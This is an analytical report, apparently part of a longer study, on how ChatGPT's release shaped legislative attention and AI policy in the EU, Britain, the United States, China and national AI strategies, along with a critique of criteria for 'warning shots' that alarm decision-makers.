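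The share of articles containing language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people separately read 200 sentences with such language from each period and judged whether AI was presented as the source of the danger or in another role, such as a defence against it. The share presenting AI as the source rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Much of the change came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams, but threats with no stated mechanism also became about twice as common.

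Ryazanov and colleagues also found that articles about AI referred more often to leaders, a category that includes company executives and lawmakers. So some of the coverage recorded political attention that already existed, and a simple comparison of the two periods cannot show whether journalists prompted politicians' interest in AI or responded to it.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether a rise in one group's attention to AI predicted a later rise in another's, though with data from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT's release. He applied time-series models to 4.9 million public tweets about AI, 1,477 tweets about it from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles.

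Public attention predicted attention in Congress, and this was the strongest relationship among the three groups. It matches the Australian sequence, but Schiff warns that his methods provide only limited evidence about cause. If the public and Congress both respond to the same news, and the public responds faster, the public will appear to lead. He also cites Barberá and colleagues (2019), who found that across 100 policy topics the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

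The influence Schiff found also appeared only when the public discussed AI in general or as a source of economic innovation, not when people raised its ethical and social risks. Members of Congress tweeted about those risks almost as often as about innovation (413 tweets compared with 417), whereas the public wrote about innovation almost four times as often as about ethics. Congress's interest in ethics therefore probably came from people other than ordinary Twitter users, perhaps researchers and campaigners.

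This complicates the simple explanation that ChatGPT frightened the public, who then alarmed their representatives. If the pattern of 2017 to 2019 had held, a burst of public interest would have led politicians to talk more about AI and its economic promise. Suter and colleagues instead found that ethics and regulation accounted for most of the increase in speeches. The relationship may have changed once millions of people had used a chatbot. Alternatively, public interest may have drawn politicians' attention to AI, while their worry came from experts, company leaders and open letters. Schiff's data end too early to distinguish between these explanations.

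### Would attention have risen without ChatGPT?

The standard way to test whether an event changed a trend is an interrupted time series. An analyst estimates the trend before the event, extends it forward and compares it with what happened. For a count of speeches, the model can be written as:

attention = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T) + error

Here t is the date and T is the date of ChatGPT's release. D is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The slope of the trend before the release is b, any sudden jump at the release is c, and any change in the slope afterwards is d. If c and d are both close to zero, attention continued on its earlier trend.

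The witness counts allow a rough version of this test. The number of witnesses grew from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022. Adding the same average number each year would have given about 21 witnesses in 2023, and growing by the same average percentage would have given about 23. The actual number was 131. Two points make a crude trend, and committees do not choose witnesses by formula, but no reasonable extension of the earlier figures comes close to 131.

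Such a test can show that attention departed from its trend, and roughly when, but it cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in early 2023. Weekly counts of speeches would help only a little, because so few weeks passed between ChatGPT's release and the launch of the new Bing. Comparing attention to AI with attention to another technology, such as quantum computing, could remove the effect of a new Congress, but it would not separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's. Comparing countries would also help little, because legislators almost everywhere must have heard of ChatGPT by spring 2023.

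Several other explanations for the rise remain, some better than others. Witness counts show that interest had been growing for years before the release, and Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong increase in news coverage between 2014 and 2016. Image generators had also begun to attract attention in the summer of 2022. Given these trends, 2023 would probably have been busier than 2022 even without ChatGPT, but they gave no reason to expect a sevenfold jump in witnesses.

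In Europe, the legislative timetable is a more serious alternative explanation. The European Parliament had to debate the AI Act whether or not OpenAI released ChatGPT, so part of the increase in its speeches about AI would have happened anyway. The timetable does not explain the increase in Congress, which had no comparable bill to pass, or in Singapore and Switzerland, though Swiss politicians might have been reacting to what their neighbours were doing.

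Industry supplied 28% of the witnesses in the 2021–2022 Congress and 27% in the next one, according to Stanford HAI. Its share barely changed as committees heard from many more companies, academics and campaigners. These figures give little support to the idea that companies created the attention in 2023 by pressing their case in Washington, though they would not capture private lobbying.

The hardest rival explanation to assess is the events that followed ChatGPT, some of which would have happened without it. Another company might have launched a popular chatbot during 2023. ChatGPT probably brought forward attention that AI would have received fairly soon anyway, but this is a guess that none of these studies can test. The Australian brief does establish that ChatGPT had drawn urgent official attention in at least one government before GPT-4 was public.

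### After 2023

Attention stayed high after 2023. Congressional hearings on AI had 102 witnesses in 2025, fewer than in 2023 but still two and a half to four times the number expected from the trend up to 2022. Members of Congress proposed more AI bills in 2024 than in 2023, and mentions of AI in the 75 legislatures also rose that year.

By 2025, however, industry's share of witnesses had risen to 37%, while government's had fallen to 10% and academia's to 15%. AI companies had by then become much larger and released many more models, so a hearing held more than two years after ChatGPT's release cannot be attributed directly to it. The release may have contributed indirectly, because legislators who had hired staff, joined working groups and drafted bills in 2023 had reasons to keep returning to the subject.

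The evidence that attention lasted is weaker for other countries. The speeches Suter and colleagues studied end in 2024, and the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 edition lists no new count of mentions in legislatures, so the American hearings are the main measure for 2025.

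## What ChatGPT changed in laws, institutions and national AI strategies

The attention that followed ChatGPT's release led to very different policies. The European Union rewrote part of a law it was already negotiating. Britain founded an institute to test advanced models but passed no AI law. The US president signed a long executive order on AI, which his successor revoked less than fifteen months later. China extended its controls on online content to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material). Governments published national AI strategies at about the same rate as before.

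Governments had begun much of this work before 30 November 2022, so a list of everything they did in 2023 overstates ChatGPT's effect.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing. This approach works badly for a system with no fixed use, because the company that builds it may not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or sort job applications.

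National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the EU, were working on this problem by May 2022. That month, under France's rotating presidency, the Council (2022) drafted a text that defined a "general purpose AI system" and set duties that providers had to meet before putting one on the market. The definition covered tasks such as recognising images and speech, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Those examples suggest that officials were thinking more of components shared by many products than of a chatbot anyone could talk to.

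The software industry objected to the French text, which would have required providers of general-purpose systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, inform users and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. In BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, several trade associations complained that the text departed from the law's original purpose and threatened the development of AI in Europe.

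The Czech presidency, which followed the French one in July, weakened the proposal. Under the draft that the Council of the EU (2022) discussed in September, these duties would no longer apply directly to general-purpose systems. Instead, the Commission would later specify how they should apply through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. It would first have to consult and study the likely effects, and the member states would keep the final say.

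The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Czech text on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, according to the Council of the EU's note *General approach* (2022). Ministers adopted it on 6 December, and the Council's press release *Council of EU* (2022) describes the same arrangement. Officials had therefore finished the text before the public saw ChatGPT, although the adoption date makes it look like a quick response.

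The European Parliament, which has to agree EU laws with the Council, was still working on its own version. Its committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023 but did so in May, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. In *AI Act*, its announcement of the vote, the Parliament promised special rules for "general-purpose AI and foundation models like GPT". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its press release, which the Bulgarian Industrial Association reprinted as *MEPS READY TO NEGOTIATE FIRST-EVER RULES FOR SAFE AND TRANSPARENT AI*, named ChatGPT as a system that would have to disclose that its content was AI-generated.

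These announcements are the most direct evidence that ChatGPT influenced the law. The Council had mentioned no product in its press release six months earlier, whereas Parliament used OpenAI's products to explain what its new rules were for. But a press officer may have picked a famous example to illustrate a rule that legislators wanted anyway. Extra work on foundation models could explain the delay to the committee vote, but members were also arguing about facial recognition and other matters.

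The Council's version covered general-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk purposes and left the details for later, while Parliament's wrote duties into the law itself and applied them to the underlying models before anyone built them into a product. In *Preparation for the trilogue*, a note of 28 November 2023 for the final talks with Parliament, the Council of the EU (2023) judged that both versions came from the same concerns and proposed to merge them. The Council used a new term in the note, "general-purpose AI model", and defined it partly by training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, a method used to train large language models.

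Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. *Analysis of the final compromise text* (Council of the EU, 2024) lists the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could seriously harm society, public health or national security across the EU, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

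The law initially identifies these riskier models by the amount of computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Council had wanted 10^26 and Parliament had wanted a figure below 10^25 before the two agreed on 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as how many business users the model has, and must update the threshold as technology changes.

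The EU also created an AI Office inside the Commission to oversee general-purpose models, although national authorities supervise most AI systems under the Act. The Council expected the office to be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) finds that ChatGPT caught European policymakers "off-guard" and led to significant changes in the Act. The claim about surprise is harder to defend, because governments had already been arguing over general-purpose AI for at least six months. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI in some form. Parliament might also have demanded stricter rules than the Council, because it had not yet voted when the chatbot appeared. But Parliament would have had less reason to aim those rules at large language models, and the Council would have had less reason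 to accept a central enforcer. The rest of the Act, including most of the high-risk duties, stems much more from the 2021 proposal than from ChatGPT.

The quickest legal action in Europe relied on EU privacy rules that had applied since 2018. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority accused OpenAI of collecting users' data unlawfully and failing to keep children away from unsuitable content. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy (*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, 2024). It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data and adding an age check.

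### Britain's safety institute and the Bletchley summit

Before ChatGPT's release, Britain had chosen a much lighter approach to AI regulation than the EU. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, traces it to a government policy paper of July 2022. The government wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with the medicines regulator, for example, covering medical AI. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that progress at companies such as London-based DeepMind had caused some concern in Britain about catastrophic risks since around 2012. Regulators at the time were mostly discussing bias and discrimination.

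The British government published a white paper, a formal statement of its plans, on 29 March 2023. GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks, but officials had had four months to react to ChatGPT. The white paper still proposed to continue the approach of 2022, as *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* explains, and repeated the ambition to make the country an "AI superpower". If ChatGPT's release had been enough on its own to change British policy, the change should have appeared in the white paper.

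The change came over the next few months. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety. That month former prime minister Tony Blair and former foreign secretary William Hague called for a national laboratory that would work with companies and other countries on safe AI. They also wanted Britain and its allies to push for a UN framework of urgent safeguards.

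The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak used it to launch the AI Safety Institute, a government body that grew out of the taskforce and tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The United States announced its own institute in the same week.

Cheung's *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025) argues that the release of well-known generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 spread fears of existential threats, and that British policymakers came to see AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. In her account, the government then changed its approach in response to the crisis it perceived. Cheung also argues that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a form of power. This draws attention to who persuaded ministers that there was a crisis, as well as to the technology.

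Her explanation fits the order of events better than a direct effect of ChatGPT does. British policy stayed the same after people had tried the chatbot and changed only after GPT-4, the open letters and the meetings with company heads. The warning shot for British ministers was probably this cluster of events. The government also had other motives. It had already promised to make Britain an AI superpower, and hosting a summit suited that aim. A sense of crisis would have made hosting one easier.

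The shift was also narrower than the summit suggested. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government continued to rely on existing regulators and proposed no new AI law. It did accept, PoliticsHome reported, that all countries would eventually need binding measures. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) cautions that governments often claim to act in the public interest without settling who the public is. She lists job losses in the press and film industries among AI's effects, and an institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities does little to address those losses.

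The international agreements of that autumn were voluntary as well. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most advanced general-purpose models could do harm if people misused them, for example for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or failed to understand or control them. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier international agreements had already covered most of the declaration's other concerns, such as fairness and privacy.

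The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, had set up the Hiroshima process on generative AI in May 2023 and published a code of conduct in October. The code's eleven recommended actions for developers include testing for risks such as "self-replication", in which a system copies itself, and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix*, counts the Hiroshima process and the British summit among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, and connects them to the controversies that followed ChatGPT's launch. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the code and the declaration as direct responses to recent advances, though both built on principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. ChatGPT gave these efforts a new subject and more urgency, but it did not make governments willing to accept binding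 commitments.

### Executive Order 14110

American officials had also treated AI as a matter of national security before ChatGPT. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large models, and of the equipment for making them. It justified the controls mainly by citing China's military use of advanced computing. ChatGPT cannot have caused the controls, although they are sometimes listed with the policies that came after it.

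The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was meanwhile finishing a voluntary guide to help organisations manage the risks of AI. Congress had ordered the guide in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published drafts in March and August 2022. The guide was nearly complete when ChatGPT was released, but because the final version came out in January 2023, it too can look like a response to ChatGPT. NIST's later supplement on generative AI is much easier to connect to ChatGPT and the models that followed.

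In October 2022, the White House also published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, its main statement on AI within the United States. The blueprint set out voluntary guidelines on fairness, accountability and transparency in automated decisions that affect people's rights. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT accelerated the discussion in Washington and changed its subject. Policymakers had mostly worried about harm from how organisations used AI, for example to decide who gets a loan, but they now worried more about what the models themselves might become able to do.

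President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 after months of congressional hearings, reflects this change. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not need a vote in Congress. Biden used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. The Council of the EU proposed the same threshold a month later. The order also directed agencies to develop tests for whether models could contribute to cyber, nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and to work on marking content as AI-generated.

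The order still covered civil rights, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI, so national security joined the blueprint's concerns rather than replacing them. The account of the shift comes from a workshop that Google organised with two universities. Google employees helped write it, and the company had an interest in how governments regulated such models. The account is an expert judgement, not a measurement, but a comparison of the two White House documents supports it, since the blueprint had no reporting duty based on the size of a model.

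ChatGPT's own contribution to the order is harder to identify. Biden signed it eleven months after ChatGPT's release, when officials had also seen GPT-4, read the open letters and met the companies' leaders. The October 2022 chip controls suggest that some officials were willing to treat computing power as a security problem before ChatGPT. ChatGPT and its successors seem to have led them to apply that view to American companies as well as Chinese ones.

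### China's generative AI measures

China had already adopted binding rules for AI-generated content when ChatGPT was released. In 2021, it adopted rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, regulators adopted rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for creating or altering media with AI. People often call these the deepfake rules, but they also covered text from chatbots and required providers to label some kinds of content. They took effect in January 2023.

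Regulators published another draft in April 2023, this time on generative AI, and issued the final version in July as "interim measures". Christodorescu and colleagues explain that providers must meet requirements on the sources and content of their training data, assess their own systems against detailed standards, and accept liability for what the systems produce. If a model generates illegal content, which in China includes much political speech, the provider must tell the authorities and suspend the system until it is retrained or otherwise corrected.

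The final measures were much weaker than the draft. The April draft required providers to guarantee that training data and answers were true, which no developer of a language model could have done. Regulators dropped that requirement in July and added articles to promote innovation. The draft would also have covered research, but the final measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a hospital or factory can use generative AI internally without complying.

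Christodorescu and colleagues read these changes as a compromise between censorship and the wish to lead in AI, which China had made a goal in a 2017 national plan. Their interpretation is plausible because the government kept its controls on public speech while it relaxed those on research and industry and supported its own companies.

The connection to ChatGPT is weaker in China than in the EU. Chinese regulators had issued new rules in each of the previous two years, so another set in 2023 was not surprising. But they had adopted rules covering chatbot text only in November 2022, and by April 2023 they thought the subject needed new rules. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, and the search company Baidu had released a rival, Ernie Bot, in March. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT set off a race to build Chinese chatbots, and regulators responded to those products.

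### The number of national AI strategies

The Option Space includes national AI strategies among the initiatives that originated in the "ChatGPT moment". If this were true of strategies in general, we would expect governments to have published noticeably more of them from 2023. The best available count is in Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and analysed the 74 documents they could obtain in English.

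| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

The peak came in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's success could have influenced anyone. Governments published 25 of these documents in the three years up to the end of 2022 and 23 in the three years after. (One chart in the paper gives six strategies for 2025, but only five is consistent with the total of 74.)

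Faveri and Bhasin counted revised strategies as additional documents, so some of the twelve strategies from 2024 came from countries that already had one. Spain and Ireland, for example, both published their second that year. Counting countries avoids this problem and includes strategies in other languages. Forty-nine countries had published a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. That is an average of 9.5 new countries a year in the two years before ChatGPT and 9 a year in the three years after it.

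ChatGPT may have had an effect even though the rate stayed flat. A strategy can take a year or more to write, and the increase from six in 2023 to twelve in 2024 would fit a delayed reaction. Most countries with large AI industries also had a strategy by 2022, so the rate might have fallen if ChatGPT had not renewed interest. Another 30 countries were writing one at the end of 2025. The yearly count is also incomplete. Faveri and Bhasin report that they excluded eleven strategies because of their language, but their appendix marks twenty countries' strategies as not in English.

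### What the strategies contain

ChatGPT could have changed what governments put in their strategies without changing how many they published. To compare the contents, Faveri and Bhasin read each document and recorded which goals, methods and principles it included.

Most of what they found had little to do with ChatGPT. Support for national research appears in 71 of the 74 strategies and the ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity is an aim in 61 and becoming a leader in AI is an aim in 59, and both were common in every year from 2017. Only 23 strategies include human rights as a goal and 15 include national security, and fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation and regulation. References to reliable and explainable AI began to increase after 2020. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) likewise dates a new wave of strategies, with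 more emphasis on managing risk, to 2021, but it relies on earlier research for this and examines no more than twenty strategies.

Faveri and Bhasin also observe that by 2025 many large economies had revised their strategies or were doing so, and that the newer plans gave more weight to computing power, control over national data and AI safety. These are the subjects where one would most expect ChatGPT to have had an influence. But the categories Faveri and Bhasin used for the 74 documents did not measure this shift, and they recommend adding these subjects in future work. Their statistics could therefore look stable even if governments had changed their minds about the purpose of an AI strategy.

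Comparing the same country's strategies from before and after ChatGPT gives a clearer, though much less systematic, picture. Singapore built its first strategy, in 2019, around five national projects, including planning freight and predicting chronic disease. In its second, in December 2023, it addressed generative AI directly, planned for more computing power and aimed to expand its AI workforce to 15,000 people. Spain's 2020 strategy focused on research, skills and the use of AI across the economy. In 2024 the government kept those aims, with more university courses and training grants, and added a publicly funded family of language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages.

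The British government acknowledged extreme risks from AI before ChatGPT's release, writing in its 2021 strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that did not share human aims. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 was mainly about economic growth and proposed to increase publicly owned computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. If anything, the later document put less emphasis on catastrophic risk.

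All three governments kept their earlier economic aims and became more interested in large models and the computing power needed to train and run them. ChatGPT is a likely reason, since it made such models familiar. But governments revise old strategies anyway. Canada updated its strategy in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again emphasised research and productivity.

### What remained by 2026

The American measures were the easiest to undo. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the duty to report large training runs lapsed with it. Because the order did not need Congress's approval, Biden could issue it within a year of ChatGPT's release and Trump could revoke it within hours of taking office. But NIST's guide and its supplement on generative AI remained available, and the American safety institute continued as the Center for AI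 Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety.

Britain's institute also outlasted the government that created it and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The binding measures that ministers had expected in 2024 did not follow. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on the most advanced models. China, by contrast, expanded its binding rules in September 2025, when more detailed requirements for labelling AI-generated content took effect.

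The EU's rules on general-purpose models have taken effect in stages. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for these models began to apply a year later. Negotiators agreed to delay the Commission's power to fine providers by another year, to August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

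Other parts of the Act have been delayed. In 2026 the EU amended it through the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify compliance. In April, during the negotiations, the Council of the EU (2026) was still discussing a six-month transition for companies that had to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. It was also discussing how to divide supervision between the AI Office and national authorities when the same company builds both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it.

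The amendments entered into force on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. They postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission proposed the high-risk duties in 2021, long before ChatGPT's release, but they do not yet apply, while the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators rewrote after the release, are already in effect.

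## What makes a demonstration alarm decision-makers

The 2026 essay discussed earlier, which argues for halting progress towards superhuman AI, lists eight criteria for a successful warning shot. It bases the list on examples and does not test it against a sample of past events. It also calls for acting now instead of waiting for a warning shot, so a demanding list suits its argument. The list is still a useful checklist, because each criterion identifies a different way an alarming event can fail to change anything.

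| Criterion | What it requires | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen, given current knowledge | An event that never happens cannot warn anyone |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger danger | A late warning leaves nothing to prevent |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Officials ignore much of what reaches them |
| Sudden | The event or its visible effects occur within a short time | People get used to slow change without noticing how far it has gone |
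| Unexpected | It falls outside what observers thought plausible | People who fully expected an event have no reason to revise their beliefs |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it or clearly contributed | Otherwise they respond to some other problem |
| Produces backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Enthusiasm, or spending on defences, lets development continue |
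| Response available | Advocates have a credible policy ready | Governments tend to adopt what is ready and looks easy |

An event has to be likely and timely to serve as a warning. Whether it alarms people depends on how visceral, sudden and unexpected it is, and whether they become alarmed about AI depends on whether they attribute the event to AI. What they do next depends partly on backlash and on whether a response is available. For example, a drone attack could be visceral, sudden, unexpected and clearly attributable to AI, and a government could still respond by acquiring its own drones.

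The backlash criterion depends heavily on the writers' aims. They count hostility to AI development as success because they want development to stop. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks might prefer a government that stayed calm and paid for better defences.

The criteria are presented as requirements, but the hole in the ozone layer did not meet all of them. Nobody could see or feel it, and it had formed over years, but the preparations already in place seem to have made up for the lack of drama. The criteria are not weighted, so it is unclear how much one quality can compensate for another. With eight criteria, it is also easy to explain any failure afterwards by pointing to one that was not met.

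Probability theory gives a precise reason why surprise matters. Let D mean that the larger danger is real, and let E be the event. By Bayes' rule, a person who sees E should revise their belief in D like this:

P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) / P(E)

P(E | D) is the chance of the event if the danger is real. It cannot exceed 1, so the event can multiply an official's belief in the danger by at most 1/P(E). An official who already thought the event 80% likely can become at most 1.25 times as confident that the danger is real. One who gave it a 1% chance could become up to 100 times as confident, but only if the danger would have made the event almost certain.

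Surprise and emotional force can conflict. The essay argues that decades of films about killer robots would make footage of an armed robot confronting a person more frightening, but that fiction and years of warnings have made cyberattacks less surprising. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, opened twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island and may have made it both more frightening and less surprising.

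### ChatGPT and the eight criteria

Well before November 2022, an event like ChatGPT's release was already likely, because DeepMind had a comparable chatbot. Whether the release came early enough to be a useful warning depends on the danger. It gave schools no warning of cheating, because students could cheat with it from the first day. As a warning about much more capable systems, it came early enough for the European Parliament to change its version of the AI Act.

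ChatGPT made a strong impression without hurting anyone. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that public debate about AI is usually abstract and remote from daily life, whereas ChatGPT let people form opinions from their own use. The essay on warning shots similarly contrasts two cyberattacks. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the resulting shutdown led to queues at petrol stations and panic buying. A technically more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community. People seem to notice what affects their daily routine, and ChatGPT could change how they did homework and wrote emails.

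The release was sudden because the public gained access all at once, although the technology had developed over several years. It surprised politicians more than specialists. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, official record, 2024). Attribution was easy because OpenAI presented the product as AI. After a pandemic, by contrast, investigators might never learn whether AI had helped someone design the virus.

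ChatGPT fits least well on backlash. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed tweets from 1.6 million users in 117 countries. They used a later OpenAI model to classify each tweet's attitude to the chatbot, and its classifications were 87% accurate in a manual check. About 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% positive, which leaves about 18% negative.

Reactions to ChatGPT varied by occupation, and people who write for a living were more sceptical than technical workers. A one-unit increase in the measure of writing skill reduced the odds that a tweet was positive rather than neutral by about 10%. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors were prominent among those who objected, raising concerns about ethics, artistic integrity and the value of creative work.

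Reactions also varied with national culture. Users in more individualistic countries joined the discussion earlier and were more critical, although the researchers had predicted they would be more positive. In countries where people tend to be less comfortable with uncertainty, users were less likely to post praise but no slower to join. The researchers gave everyone in a country the same cultural score, so these results are weak evidence about individuals.

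Twitter users include academics, journalists and consultants, who advise politicians but don't make the decisions themselves. A minister who asked such advisers about ChatGPT in early 2023 would probably have heard more enthusiasm than hostility.

Some governments had a response more readily available than others. The EU was negotiating a bill and could add rules on general-purpose models to it. In the United States, Fortune (2023) reported in May that there was no immediate sign Congress would write sweeping new rules, although federal agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

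ChatGPT therefore did well on the criteria for getting attention, but less consistently on those that determine what governments do with it. This fits the varied policies that followed but doesn't confirm the list, because the essay was written with knowledge of what happened after ChatGPT's release.

### Trying a system and reading about it

Ministers could try ChatGPT themselves, unlike most of the AI research they had read about. This may suggest that first-hand experience alarms people more than reports do, an idea that psychological research only partly supports.

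In an experiment published in 2004, the psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev asked people to choose between gambles. Some participants read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others learned them by pressing buttons on a screen and watching the results. Those who read the probabilities chose as if rare outcomes mattered more than their probability justified, while those who learned from experience chose as if they mattered less. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare outcomes.

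The same thing can happen with a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a hundred. A minister who has thirty conversations with it has a 74% chance of never seeing a dangerous answer, and may conclude that the system is safe. A colleague who reads about the 1% failure rate in a brief will at least know the problem exists.

Experience should therefore teach officials more about what AI can do than about its rare or future dangers. A few minutes with ChatGPT could show them that a machine could write a passable speech, but no amount of use in 2023 could show what a later model might do. Still, reports of a danger may not be enough to make people afraid of it. Weber argued in 2006 that global warming did not yet scare most people partly because they had not experienced its effects. Small gambles in a laboratory are very different from decisions in government, so the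 experiment can only suggest how officials might react.

### What Biden and the senators saw

President Biden's case is unusually well documented. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, describes what he saw in the months before he signed the executive order of October 2023. According to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, Biden saw fake AI images of himself and his dog, read bad poetry written by AI, and encountered voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's voice into an entire fake conversation. One weekend at Camp David, he and Reed watched a Mission: Impossible film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

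Fortune (2023) noted that the order had been months in the making and that, according to Reed, the technology had already impressed and alarmed Biden before he watched the film. The order therefore cannot have originated with the film. Reed said only that the film gave Biden more to worry about.

The demonstrations seem to have influenced some parts of the order more than others. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. He also wanted to protect older Americans from phone scammers who imitate relatives. Both concerns follow directly from the fake pictures and the cloned voices. The order also covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Reed mentioned no demonstration involving either. Biden's advisers, or the experts and executives he met, probably raised these dangers with him.

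Biden had many sources of advice, so it is unclear from this record how much the demonstrations contributed. His council of science advisers focused on AI at two meetings, and his cabinet discussed it at two more. He questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several gatherings, and at one in San Francisco in June he told the advocates to take as long as they needed. Scientists showed him benefits too, such as using AI to model extreme floods. Reed also had a reason to portray the president as engaged, and the report appeared on the day Biden was due to sign the order.

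Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the Senate hearing in May with a demonstration. He played a recording of what sounded like his own voice, warning about what happens when technology moves faster than regulation. He then revealed that ChatGPT had written the words and that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator’s Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023) reports that people in the room chuckled at the revelation.

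Blumenthal acknowledged that people might find the recording funny, but said he had wondered what would have happened if it had contained an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership, a prospect he called "more than a little scary". His reaction meets the definition of a warning shot, since he took a harmless recording as evidence of something worse. However, he had already convened the hearing as the first in a series meant to write rules for AI. The recording may have helped him persuade others, but it cannot explain why he first became concerned.

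Other senators at the hearing relied more on what people had told them. Hawley said a psychiatry researcher he spoke with the night before had compared large language models to the invention of the internet. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Senator Richard Durbin said experts had suggested to him that AI was a different kind of technology, not just a faster version of what came before, and he called its danger "profound". In their opening remarks, neither man mentioned using a chatbot, so reports can evidently make people worry about AI, or at least say that they do.

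Blumenthal and Biden also both regretted the government's slow response to social media. Blumenthal told the hearing that Congress had failed to act in time and now had an obligation to do better on AI. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden thought young Americans were suffering because the government had acted late. This regret may have made both men readier to see an impressive demonstration as a warning. The eight criteria cover the event and the policies available when it happens, but not the audience's memory of earlier mistakes.

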